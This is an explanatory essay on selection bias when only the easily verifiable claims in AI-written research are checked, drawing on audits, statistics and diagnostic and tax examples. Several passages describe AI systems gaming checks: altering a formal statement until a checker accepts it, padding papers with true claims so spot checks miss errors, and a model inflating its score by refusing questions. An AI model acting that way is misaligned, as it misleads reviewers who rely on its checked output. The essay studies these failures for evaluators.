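# Selection bias when only the easily verifiable parts of AI research get checked

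## What gets checked in AI-generated research, and what does not?

AI systems can now take a research project from literature review to finished manuscript, and they produce manuscripts faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one public repository. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, expect software to do most of whatever checking such output receives. Software can look up a reference, rerun a script or go through a formal proof step by step. It is much less useful for judging whether an experiment would give the same result if repeated, or whether the results support the paper's interpretation. People who judge whole papers by the parts that software has tested therefore risk *selection bias*, the error that arises when the cases examined differ systematically from the cases the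 conclusion covers.

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that looked for fabricated references among 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from the University of Minnesota, software fetched the database record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with the details printed in the paper. Mismatches went through several filters and then a search of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

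The trend is alarming, but the 4,046 references are only about one in 24,000 of those tested. The software tested only whether each cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Errors of the second kind are far more common. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies in which people compared medical papers with the sources they cite. It found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. Those studies cover older papers and other journals, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but differences in the samples are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

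The audit also has a similar but narrower gap. Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the 125.6 million they had extracted, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A paper that never existed has no identifier of its own, so fabrications are probably more common among the excluded references, though nobody knows by how much.

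### The claims in one paper

In an invented example, an AI system writes a paper on antibiotic resistance. It has trained a model to predict from a bacterium's genome whether an antibiotic will kill it, proved a theorem about the model's errors, and had a contract laboratory test one of the predictions. The paper makes many *claims*, meaning single statements that can be true or false, or supported or unsupported. Eight are enough for this example.

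| Kind of claim | Claim in the invented paper | What a check consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Earlier work tied gene R to resistance (with a citation) | Look up the cited work, then read it to see whether it supports the sentence |
| Reported number | The model is right for 91.2% of 4,000 strains | Rerun the code on the data and compare |
| Description of method | No hospital supplied strains for both training and testing | Read the code beside the method section |
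| Formal result | A theorem limits the model's error on new strains | Have a mathematician read the proof, or translate it so that a computer can check every step |
| Laboratory finding | Deleting gene R makes resistant bacteria susceptible again | Repeat the experiment in another laboratory |
| Interpretation | Gene R causes resistance by pumping the drug out of the cell | Work out rival explanations and test them |
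| Novelty | Nobody has reported this role of gene R before | Search the literature and ask specialists |
| Importance | The finding opens a route to new treatments | Ask experts, and wait |

Looking up a reference costs next to nothing, which is how one team could do it 97 million times. Reading the source is slower, and with AI-written text it is where most of the trouble lies. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, audited 4,863 citations that AI agents had attached to their answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, by the estimate of an AI judge; a judge from a different family of models put it at 10.6%. One agent gave the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine as about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. (The figure was roughly right. Only the link was wrong.)

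Checking reported numbers used to take a lot of work. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions an effort in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers, and Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, describe an earlier attempt to reproduce highly cited AI studies in which 14 of 22 tries reached a limit of 40 working hours. Coding agents have reduced this work. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the original data and code of 54 papers, and Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right. They had picked tasks whose correct outcome they already knew, so the figure applies to papers whose materials are in order or plainly incomplete, and doesn't estimate how much social science reproduces. A more demanding check is to test whether a result holds under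 other reasonable analyses of the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that this took two to five hours of agent time and a median cost of $56 per paper, and a plain rerun should cost less.

Checking a paper's description of its method against its code takes a few calls to a language model, if the code is available. Snelleman and colleagues estimate that about 70% of empirical papers at leading AI venues publish their code, and 6.7% of the links they followed were dead. For a theorem, the main work is *formalisation*, which means translating the mathematical text into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. The check itself then takes little effort. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean version.

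Laboratory findings are much more expensive to check. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50. Each cost about $53,000, and it took an average of 197 weeks to go from choosing a paper to having the replication report accepted. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to design a repeat without asking the original authors for more information.

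No fixed procedure settles questions of interpretation, novelty or importance, so there is no comparable estimate of what it takes to check them. They also differ in difficulty. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that a reviewer can often form a first view of novelty and significance from an abstract and a figure, while deciding whether the evidence supports a claim means tracing long chains of reasoning. A specialist may recognise an old idea in a minute, but it is much harder to be sure that nobody has published an idea before.

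Ordinary peer review fills less of this gap than many people suppose. Szabo (2026) notes in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing* that reviewers usually do not reanalyse data; they judge whether a manuscript seems plausible and coherent. AI reviewers now do something similar. To test them, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, including faulty causal inferences, overgeneralisations and statistical slips. General-purpose models cost between half a cent and 40 cents per paper, and one commercial tool cost about $50. The best system caught 71 of the errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

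Software can check some of a paper's interpretations, as well as its numbers, with little effort by reading the text. But a reader, human or machine, can only find faults that show in the text, and reading alone can't establish whether bacteria without gene R really die.

Here, an *easy-to-check claim* is one that software or a quick inspection can test with little effort, while a *hard-to-check claim* needs an experiment, long expert work or a judgment. A single sentence can involve both kinds. For example, it is easy to check whether a cited paper exists, but harder to check whether it supports the statement it is cited for.

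### Claim, artefact and verdict

Even an easy check can fail to test the author's claim. Eigner and colleagues distinguish three objects in every check. The claim is what the author states. The *artefact* is what a tool actually examines, such as a formal statement, a script or a data file. The *verdict* is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted" or a number. A well-tested tool gives reliable verdicts about its artefacts, but it does not guarantee *fidelity*, which means that the artefact accurately represents the claim.

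In the invented paper, no hospital is supposed to supply strains for both training and testing. Suppose the script instead splits the 4,000 strains at random, so that near-identical bacteria from one ward end up in both sets. An agent reruns the script on the same data, gets the published 91.2%, and correctly confirms that the number reproduces. But the paper's claim was about bacteria from unfamiliar hospitals, and nobody has computed the figure for those. It could be much lower.

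The mismatch can arise even without sloppy coding. An AI system often writes the artefact itself, working from the author's text. If the only measure of success is that the tool accepts the result, the system revises its translation until the tool does, and the easiest way to achieve this may be to change the statement slightly. In mathematics, this can leave a valid proof of a similar but different theorem. Eigner and colleagues also warn that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other, so their agreement is no evidence that the translation is faithful.

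A check's label can suggest a broader test than the one performed. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes an audit of a generated report with an entry for "citation authenticity". Someone who saw only that label would probably assume more than the entry tests, which is that the PDF files exist and that the article cites each reference somewhere in its body. The audit found no substantive mismatch, but the write-up adds that this does not replace a separate audit of the claims.

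### How designers choose what to check

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google Cloud propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence in *ScientistOne* (2026). It requires every claim to have *provenance*, a recorded path back to the data, code, run or source on which it rests. The standard names four types of claim:

- A citation claim ("Smith et al. showed X") needs a cited work that exists and whose content fits the description.
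- A numerical claim ("achieves 87.3%") needs a recorded output, such as an execution log, that contains the number.
- A methodological claim ("we use a 3-layer" network) needs code that does what the text describes.
- A conclusion claim ("outperforms baseline by 5%") has to follow from numerical or methodological claims by reasoning that someone can verify.

Meng and colleagues write that their list of four types is not exhaustive and covers those that are "tractably verifiable with current tools". Others, such as qualitative observations and theoretical properties, need expertise or subjective judgment that is harder to automate. In the antibiotic paper, the standard would cover the citation, the 91.2% figure, the split by hospital and any measurements the laboratory has on file, but not the theorem, the novelty or the importance. The drug-pumping mechanism might count as a conclusion claim,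 although the example they give is a difference between two scores, which is much simpler to derive.

Their audit of finished papers is narrower than the standard. It reruns the submitted solution and compares the score, searches the code for violations of the task's rules, looks up each reference, and compares the method section with the code. No check in it is aimed at conclusion claims. For references it asks only whether the work exists, although the standard also demands that the content fit. (Their own paper-writing system does compare citations with the abstracts of the cited works.)

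In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) similarly restricted their AI checker for published AI papers to mistakes with a clear right answer. They instructed the models not to comment on experimental design, novelty or writing quality. The restriction makes sense because it made the findings easier for human experts to verify. The experts reviewed 316 findings and confirmed 83.2% of them, which would have been much harder to do with opinions about importance.

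The choice is still *checking by convenience*, which means choosing claims by how easy they are to check rather than at random or by importance. Careful, honest people can do this. It becomes a problem when a reader takes the result as a judgment on the whole paper.

### Too few checks, bad checks and unrepresentative checks

Three different faults can spoil an estimate of how reliable a paper is, and they call for different remedies.

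One problem is checking too few claims. Suppose the antibiotic paper makes 200 claims, and a reviewer picks 20 at random, tests each one properly and finds two wrong. The *apparent error rate*, the share of wrong claims among those checked, is 10%. The *true error rate*, the share among all claims, could plausibly be between about 1% and about 30%. That range is wide, but random selection does not bias the estimate towards either end, and checking more randomly chosen claims will narrow it.

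Bad checking produces wrong verdicts. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in papers, their checker found only 60% of them. Ten of the tasks Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code were impossible because data or code was missing, and it recognised all ten. When they also gave it the published paper, its accuracy on those tasks fell to 63.3%, apparently because it tended to take the expected number from the paper. A better tool or a better set-up, such as withholding the paper, helps reduce these errors.

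Selection bias comes from checking an unrepresentative part of the research, so checking more cases or checking them more accurately does not remove it. The *Lancet* audit covered many references, and 91% of those it flagged were fabricated, although *Practical Neurology* notes that Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. Checking ten times as many references with a flawless tool would give a more accurate count of cited works that do not exist, but no more evidence of whether the existing ones support the sentences that cite them.

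An unrepresentative selection doesn't distort the estimate if the unchecked claims are wrong exactly as often as the checked ones. If the story about gene R and its pump were as likely to be right as the 91.2% figure, a reader could safely judge the story by checking the figure. The distortion grows with the difference between the two error rates and with the share of the paper that nobody has checked.

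## How does checking only the easy claims inflate apparent reliability?

Suppose a paper makes 100 claims. Reviewers check the 60 that are easy to verify and find 3 wrong. They skip the other 40, which are hard to verify, and 8 of those are also wrong. The apparent error rate is 3 in 60, or 5%, but the true rate is 11 in 100, or 11%. Even though the reviewers made no mistakes in their checks, a reader who applies their 5% rate to the whole paper will expect 5 errors instead of 11.

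The missing 6 percentage points follow from a little algebra. The true error rate is an average of the error rates in the two groups, each weighted by the group's share of all claims:

true error rate = (checked share × error rate of checked claims) + (unchecked share × error rate of unchecked claims)

The checked share is 1 minus the unchecked share, and the error rate of the checked claims is the apparent error rate. Substituting these and subtracting the apparent error rate from both sides leaves

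true error rate − apparent error rate = unchecked share × (error rate of unchecked claims − error rate of checked claims)

In the example, that is 0.4 × (20% − 5%) = 6 percentage points. The equation holds exactly for any set of claims, as long as every check is correct.

Survey researchers have the same problem with people who don't answer. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) explains that the bias depends both on how many people fail to respond and on how much they differ from those who do. A low response rate alone therefore need not cause much bias. The chapter cites a comparison of a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with a 50% rate, where 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. It also cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias. Similarly, if only a fifth of a paper's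 claims are checked, their error rate might still be close to that of the whole paper. The unchecked share limits how large the bias can be, but its actual size depends on error rates that nobody has measured.

### More checks of the same kind

Suppose an institute audits 100 papers with the same make-up as this one, 10,000 claims in all, and always checks the easy ones. After 60 checks and 3 errors, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 14%, which includes the true rate of 11%. After 6,000 checks and 300 errors, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 5.6%. The extra checks have made the institute much more certain of the same wrong estimate, 5%.

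The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Behind it is a more general version of the equation above, which works for any average. The error of a sample average is the product of three numbers:

- the correlation between a case's value and whether the sample includes it
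- the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the share of all cases in the sample
- the standard deviation of the values

If wrong claims count as 1 and right ones as 0, the product for the 100 claims is −0.235 × 0.816 × 0.313, or −6 percentage points. The correlation is negative because the reviewers were less likely to check a wrong claim than a right one, so their estimate of the error rate is too low.

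The formula also shows that the institute's 6,000 easy checks give an estimate only about as accurate as 27 checks on claims drawn at random from all 10,000. In Meng's own example, about 2.3 million people reported whether they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. Their answers were only about as accurate as a random sample of about 400, because of a correlation of just −0.005 between responding and supporting him. This correlation can't be calculated from the sample alone, since the sample contains no one who was left out, so the institute couldn't detect the problem by studying its 6,000 verdicts.

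Selection bias has also made large surveys inaccurate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey run through Facebook that had about 250,000 responses a week and a tiny margin of error. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points, which made it no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

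*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the survey's side, argues that Meng's measure covers only sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. Both points also apply to checking research. If the error rate among easy claims falls from 5% to 3% in two years, papers may really have improved, even though both figures understate the true rate. But that inference holds only if the gap between the apparent and true rates stayed about the same, and an AI system trained to pass the easy checks would probably widen it.

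Mistakes that the checker misses can add to the bias. The AI checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested found only 60% of the mistakes they had planted. With that hit rate and no false alarms, a checker would report an error rate of about 3% among the 60 easy claims, and the gap between the reported and true rates would grow from 6 to 8 percentage points. Better software could remove the added 2 points, but not the 6 that come from checking only the easy claims.

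Checking more of a paper's claims may not bring its apparent error rate any closer to the true one. Suppose reviewers check the 60 easiest of 100 claims and find 3 errors, an apparent error rate of 5%. The other 40 claims contain 8 errors, so the true rate is 11%, 6 points higher. The reviewers then check 20 more claims that are only slightly harder and find 1 error. They have now found 4 errors in 80 claims, so the apparent rate is still 5%. The unchecked share has halved from 40% to 20%, but the last 20 claims are very hard and 7 of them are wrong, so the error rate among unchecked claims has risen from 20% to 35%. The gap between the apparent and true rates is therefore still 0.2 × (35% − 5%) = 6 points.

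The National Research Council warns of the same problem in surveys. Managers who aim for a high response rate may send interviewers to the remaining people who are most likely to answer, which does not necessarily reduce the bias.

### When the easy claims are the worse ones

Checking only the easy claims can also make a paper look less reliable than it is. If 12 of the 60 checked claims are wrong and only 2 of the 40 unchecked ones are, the apparent error rate is 20%, but the true rate across all 100 claims is 14%.

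Journalistic fact-checking probably has a similar selection bias. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), fact checkers look for claims that matter to the public, could harm people or have been flagged by users as possible misinformation. They also drop some investigations that prove inconclusive or find nothing false. Anyone who treated their published verdicts as a representative sample of public debate would think the debate more dishonest than it is.

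Meng and colleagues at Google Cloud audited 75 AI-written papers and found that up to 21% of references were hallucinated, a terrible result for something so easy to check. The papers' conclusions may be more or less sound than their references. The audit can't determine which, because the team lists verifying citation support and conclusion claims among the problems still open. To know which way the bias runs, we would have to measure error rates for hard claims.

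Selective checking can also distort comparisons between AI systems. Suppose two systems each make 100 claims, and for both systems 5% of the checked claims and 20% of the unchecked claims are wrong. If reviewers can check 60 of the first system's claims but only 20 of the second's, the true error rates are 11% and 17%, but the systems would rank equally on the error rate among checked claims.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, found a related problem when they compared two families of Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, on mathematics questions. When a simple program marked the answers, DeepSeek scored 7.89 percentage points lower than Qwen. Three AI judges then re-examined answers the program might have wrongly rejected, and with their unanimous verdicts counted, DeepSeek scored 6.89 points higher.

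The judges had seen 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected answers but only 24 of Qwen's 77. Yang and Hou stress that this unequal coverage prevents a clean comparison, but it probably accounts for little of the swing. Of the 53 Qwen answers that the judges never saw, 49 had hit the length limit before giving a final answer, so no judge could have marked them correct. Rechecking only rejections mattered more. It could raise a model's score but never lower it, and DeepSeek had far more room to rise because 23% of its answers were up for review, against 5% of Qwen's.

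Some automatic scores cover only verifiable claims by design. *VERISCORE* (2024), for example, measures the factual accuracy of long AI-generated texts by extracting and checking these claims. This sensibly avoids marking opinions as true or false, but a high score then applies to only part of the text.

Leaving out unanswered questions can inflate a model's score even more. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more accurate. One of the resulting models refused to answer most questions in a standard test, and its score rose only because the metric ignored refusals. In their own comparison of long answers, Amatya and colleagues assigned a precision of zero to any response with no claims to check, instead of leaving it out.

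### Missing not at random

Statisticians would describe an unchecked claim as missing data, because the claim is right or wrong but nobody knows which. How much this matters depends on why the claim went unchecked. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) sets out a distinction that goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. Data are *missing at random* if, given everything researchers have observed, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, and *missing not at random* if it does.

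Someone who has only the reviewers' list of verdicts on the 100 claims is in the second situation. The reviewers checked 57 of the 89 correct claims (64%) but only 3 of the 11 wrong ones (27%). They never set out to avoid errors. They avoided expensive checks, and the errors happened to be concentrated where checks were expensive. (Medical researchers know a similar distortion in studies of diagnostic tests as verification bias.)

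Recording each claim's type helps only if reviewers have checked some claims of every type. If they had checked a random half of the reported numbers and a random tenth of the interpretations, they could estimate an error rate for each type and weight it by how common that type is. In the example, they checked no hard claims, so they cannot estimate an error rate for those.

Choosing the simplest cases within each kind would also make the method fail. The National Research Council describes a similar problem in surveys, where people who do volunteer work are more likely to respond, even within the same demographic group. Weighting the groups correctly therefore does not remove the bias.

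Reviewers cannot use the data to test the assumption that the missing verdicts resemble the others, because the test requires the missing verdicts. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Reviewers could justify it by drawing claims at random and finishing every check, but not by checking whichever claims are convenient.

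Putting all unchecked claims in one category would be equally wrong. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider the case where human reviewers confirm some good AI outputs but never check most of the others. They treat the unconfirmed outputs as unlabelled and possibly mixed in quality, so a missing verdict counts neither for nor against an output.

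We may learn little more from a failed check than from no check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents. A checker that only searches an agent's files for a reported number accepts almost every number, because the number usually appears somewhere, even if the paper attaches it to the wrong result. A stricter checker tries to trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe. It is usually right when it certifies a claim, but most of the claims it cannot certify are also traceable. Counting them all as errors would make the papers look much worse than they are.

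### How wrong could the unchecked claims be?

We can put limits on the whole paper's error rate without assuming anything about the 40 unchecked claims. If they are all right, the paper has only the 3 errors that the reviewers found, and if they are all wrong, it has 43. The true error rate is therefore between 3% and 43%.

These are *worst-case bounds*, a method that Manski has developed since 1989. In his notation, z = 1 means that researchers can observe an outcome and z = 0 that they cannot. Applied to a paper's claims, the bounds are

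P(wrong | z = 1) × P(z = 1) ≤ P(wrong) ≤ P(wrong | z = 1) × P(z = 1) + P(z = 0)

or, with the numbers from the example, 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and 0.03 + 0.4 = 0.43. The distance between the bounds is always P(z = 0), the unchecked share.

The range from 3% to 43% comes from the unchecked claims, so it is not a confidence interval. The reviewers checked all 60 easy claims, so neither bound has sampling error. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that these two kinds of uncertainty are fundamentally distinct. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but if 40% of the claims in every new batch of papers also go unchecked, the bounds stay 40 points apart however many papers the institute audits. If the audit covers only a sample of the easy claims, sampling error adds to the uncertainty from the unchecked ones.

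Checking hard claims narrows the bounds. If reviewers test 10 of the 40 and find 2 wrong, the range shrinks to between 5% and 35%. Checking the slightly harder 20 from the earlier example instead would narrow it more, to between 4% and 24%, while leaving the apparent error rate at 5%. Those extra easy checks reduce how much could be wrong, but a reader who looked only at the apparent error rate would not see that reduction.

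Many researchers find worst-case bounds too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose an early version in 1954, later played it down for roughly that reason. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest description of what the data show, and that researchers can narrow it by adding assumptions, if they state them. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

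| Assumption about the 40 unchecked claims | True error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 43% |
| They are wrong at least as often as the checked ones | 5% to 43% |
| The same, and no more than half of them are wrong | 5% to 23% |
| They are wrong exactly as often as the checked ones | 5% |

Readers who take the apparent error rate as the paper's error rate are making the assumption in the last row, usually without noticing. In this example, that assumption gives the most precise answer, but the answer is wrong.

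Combining audits can also narrow the range. Suppose specialists take another set of papers by the same AI system, check half of the claims, including many hard ones, and find errors in that half amounting to 9% of all claims. The error rate for this set is then between 9% and 59%. If both sets of papers have the same true error rate, that rate must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 9% and 43%. This assumption is reasonable if papers were assigned to the two audits at random, but not if the specialists picked papers that looked suspicious.

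### What does a clean spot check show?

Editors and readers who have checked a few claims and found nothing wrong often want to know whether they can trust the whole paper. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) answer this question with what they call the *Predictive Value of Pass* (PVP), the probability that a document is reliable given that it has passed a partial check.

In their model, a document contains n claims and a checker tests b of them, chosen at random. A reliable document has no false or unsupported claims and always passes. An unreliable one has f such claims and passes only if the checker happens to miss all of them. The probability of that is

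q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. Let p be the probability, before any check, that the document is reliable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

PVP = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose there are 1,000 documents with 10 claims each. Half are reliable, and the other half contain 2 false claims each. The checker tests 5 claims per document. All 500 reliable documents pass, and so do about 111 of the unreliable ones, because q, the probability that an unreliable document passes, is 0.22. The PVP, the share of passing documents that are reliable, is therefore 500/611, or about 0.82.

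If the documents grow to 80 claims, still with 2 false claims in each unreliable one and 5 checks per document, the checker will usually miss both false claims, and about 439 unreliable documents will pass. The share of all documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%, but the PVP drops to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 from before the check. Adding true claims makes a document more likely to pass and makes the pass less informative. Bańka and Chudziak call this true-claim padding. An AI system that adds a longer literature review and ten more correct numbers to every paper will have the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

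The model was tested on documents assembled from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or not. As the number of claims rose from 10 to 80, the measured PVP fell from 0.820 to 0.532, almost exactly as the formula predicts. This result is more a check of the arithmetic than evidence about real papers, because the simulated checker read the correct labels and so never made a mistake.

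To keep the PVP at 0.8 or above, a checker has to test 5 claims in a document of 10 but 40 in a document of 80. To keep it at 0.9 or above, the checker has to test 7 and 53. The target should depend on what is at stake. If accepting an unreliable document does four times as much harm as accepting a reliable one does good, then under the model a document should be accepted only if its PVP is at least 0.8. Five clean checks are then enough for a document of 10 claims, but not for one of 20, where the PVP is 0.64.

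Padding matters most when errors are rare. If false claims remain a fifth of the total as the document grows, the PVP falls only from 0.819 to 0.761. A few checks expose a paper that is wrong throughout, but if only two of a paper's 80 claims are seriously wrong, a few checks usually miss both.

### When the errors are out of reach

All of this assumes that every claim is equally likely to be checked. Bańka and Chudziak leave other ways of choosing claims to future work, so the following extension of their model is not a result from their paper.

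Suppose a document with 40 claims again has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that 2 of the claims are false if it is unreliable. With 5 random checks, the probability q that an unreliable document passes is 0.76, so a pass modestly raises the probability that the document is reliable, from 0.5 to about 0.57. If the checker tests only the 24 easy claims, and both errors in an unreliable document are among the 16 hard ones, every unreliable document passes, just like every reliable one. A pass then leaves the probability that the document is reliable at 0.5.

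The result depends on how many of the 2 errors are among the easy claims:

| False claims among the 24 easy ones | PVP after 5 clean easy checks | PVP after all 24 easy checks come out clean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If both errors are among the 24 easy claims, checking 5 easy claims is more likely to find one than checking 5 claims at random. If both are among the other 16, checking every easy claim finds neither. Each additional random check improves the chance of finding an error wherever the errors are, and checking all 40 claims would find both.

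In practice a checker doesn't know where the errors are. If they are equally likely to be anywhere among the 40 claims, 5 easy checks give the same 0.57 as 5 random ones, because it is enough for either the checks or the errors to be randomly distributed. Checking only the easy claims inflates apparent reliability when errors are more likely among the hard ones.

How much damage it does depends on u, the probability that all the errors in an unreliable document are out of the checker's reach. Even if the checker tests every easy claim and finds nothing wrong, the PVP can't exceed

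p / (p + (1 − p) × u)

If errors are equally likely to be anywhere, u is 0.15 and the limit is 0.87. If u is 0.8, the limit is 0.56, and checking more easy claims cannot raise it. A checker could exceed the limit by testing some of the hard claims, or by showing that papers with sound easy claims also tend to have sound hard ones, a correlation the model does not assume.

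## Where has checking by convenience misled people before?

Doctors, tax authorities and cancer researchers have all drawn conclusions about a whole group from the part they could check. Statisticians can correct the doctors' error if the doctors kept the right records. Economists have estimated the tax authorities' error but still argue about its size, and nobody knows how large the cancer researchers' error is.

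### Patients who never have a biopsy

To find out how well a scan detects cancer, researchers compare its results with those of a definitive test, such as a biopsy. A biopsy is invasive, so doctors mostly recommend it to patients whose scan looks abnormal. A study that counts only patients who had a biopsy therefore has *verification bias*.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates verification bias with 500 imaginary patients. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan looks normal for the other 400, and 40 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

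Researchers usually want to know a test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Among the 115 patients who had a biopsy, 55 had cancer and the scan flagged 50 of them, a sensitivity of 91%. It cleared 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

Both figures are probably far off, because 75% of the patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy but only 10% of those with a normal scan did. Most of the cancers the scan missed are probably among the 360 patients with a normal scan and no biopsy, so the sensitivity looks too high. That group also includes most of the healthy people the scan correctly cleared, so the specificity looks too low.

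In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction uses the rates of disease among patients who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the others have the disease. In the example, two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so the correction assumes that two-thirds of all 100 patients with an abnormal scan have it. For normal scans, the rate is 5 in 40, or 12.5%.

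| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated with cancer | Estimated without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 350 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 116.7 | 383.3 |

The corrected sensitivity is 66.7/116.7, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383.3, or 91%. The scan therefore misses more than two in five cancers but is good at clearing healthy people, which is nearly the opposite of the uncorrected result.

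The correction works only if, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. That may well be false. Suppose doctors ordered the 40 biopsies after normal scans because those patients had a family history of cancer. The other 360 patients with normal scans would then have a lower risk. If only 9 of them have cancer, rather than the 45 the correction assumes, the true sensitivity is 83%, and the corrected figure of 57% is further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

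If the study recorded family history, researchers can repeat the calculation separately for patients with and without it. They can't do this if the reason was a doctor's unrecorded hunch. In missing-data terms, the verdicts have to be missing at random given the recorded facts. Recording more facts makes this more plausible. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the method that can take the results of three screening tests into account.

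Even when the condition holds, the correction can be very imprecise. Each of the 5 cancers found after a normal scan stands for 10 patients in the table. A 95% confidence interval for 5 in 40 runs from about 4% to 27%, and that uncertainty alone puts the sensitivity anywhere between 38% and 80%. According to the title of the simulation study that supplied the example, the methods are inadequate "when there are few false negatives", meaning few diseased patients whom the test had cleared. A good test produces few false negatives by definition, so the correction is least reliable for the tests that doctors would most like to use.

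Another response is to give the remaining patients a different check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, only 57 had angiography, the definitive test. The researchers instead watched the other 74 for signs of an embolism during follow-up. Every patient gets checked this way, but if those with positive results get a more accurate check than those with negative results, both sensitivity and specificity come out too high.

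An audit of AI-written research has the same problem if experts look only at what software has flagged. Experts who reviewed findings from Bianchi and colleagues' checker learned how often the mistakes it reported were real, but not how many it had missed. The researchers could measure misses only on planted mistakes, because they knew where all of those were.

### Income that auditors don't examine

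The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random to estimate how much income people fail to report. For most taxpayers, random selection probably protects these estimates from the error in the scan example. But the auditors examined some kinds of income much more closely than others, and the income they examined least belongs mostly to the rich.

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) analysed 105,167 random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. At most income levels, auditors found that people had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, including through honest mistakes. In the top 0.01%, they found that less than 1% was unreported. Anyone who took the audits at face value would conclude that the richest Americans underreport the smallest share of their income.

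A 2025 revision of the paper by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues explains why this conclusion is unsafe. People who run a business in their own name have to show the auditor their books, and the audits found that they under-reported 37% of this income. The rich earn much more through partnerships and S corporations, which pay no corporate income tax and pass their profits on to the owners' tax returns. The audits found that only about 5% of this income was under-reported. But the auditors also audited the company's own return in less than 4% of cases, according to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021). When the IRS audited a separate random sample of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had under-reported 19.5% of their net business income.

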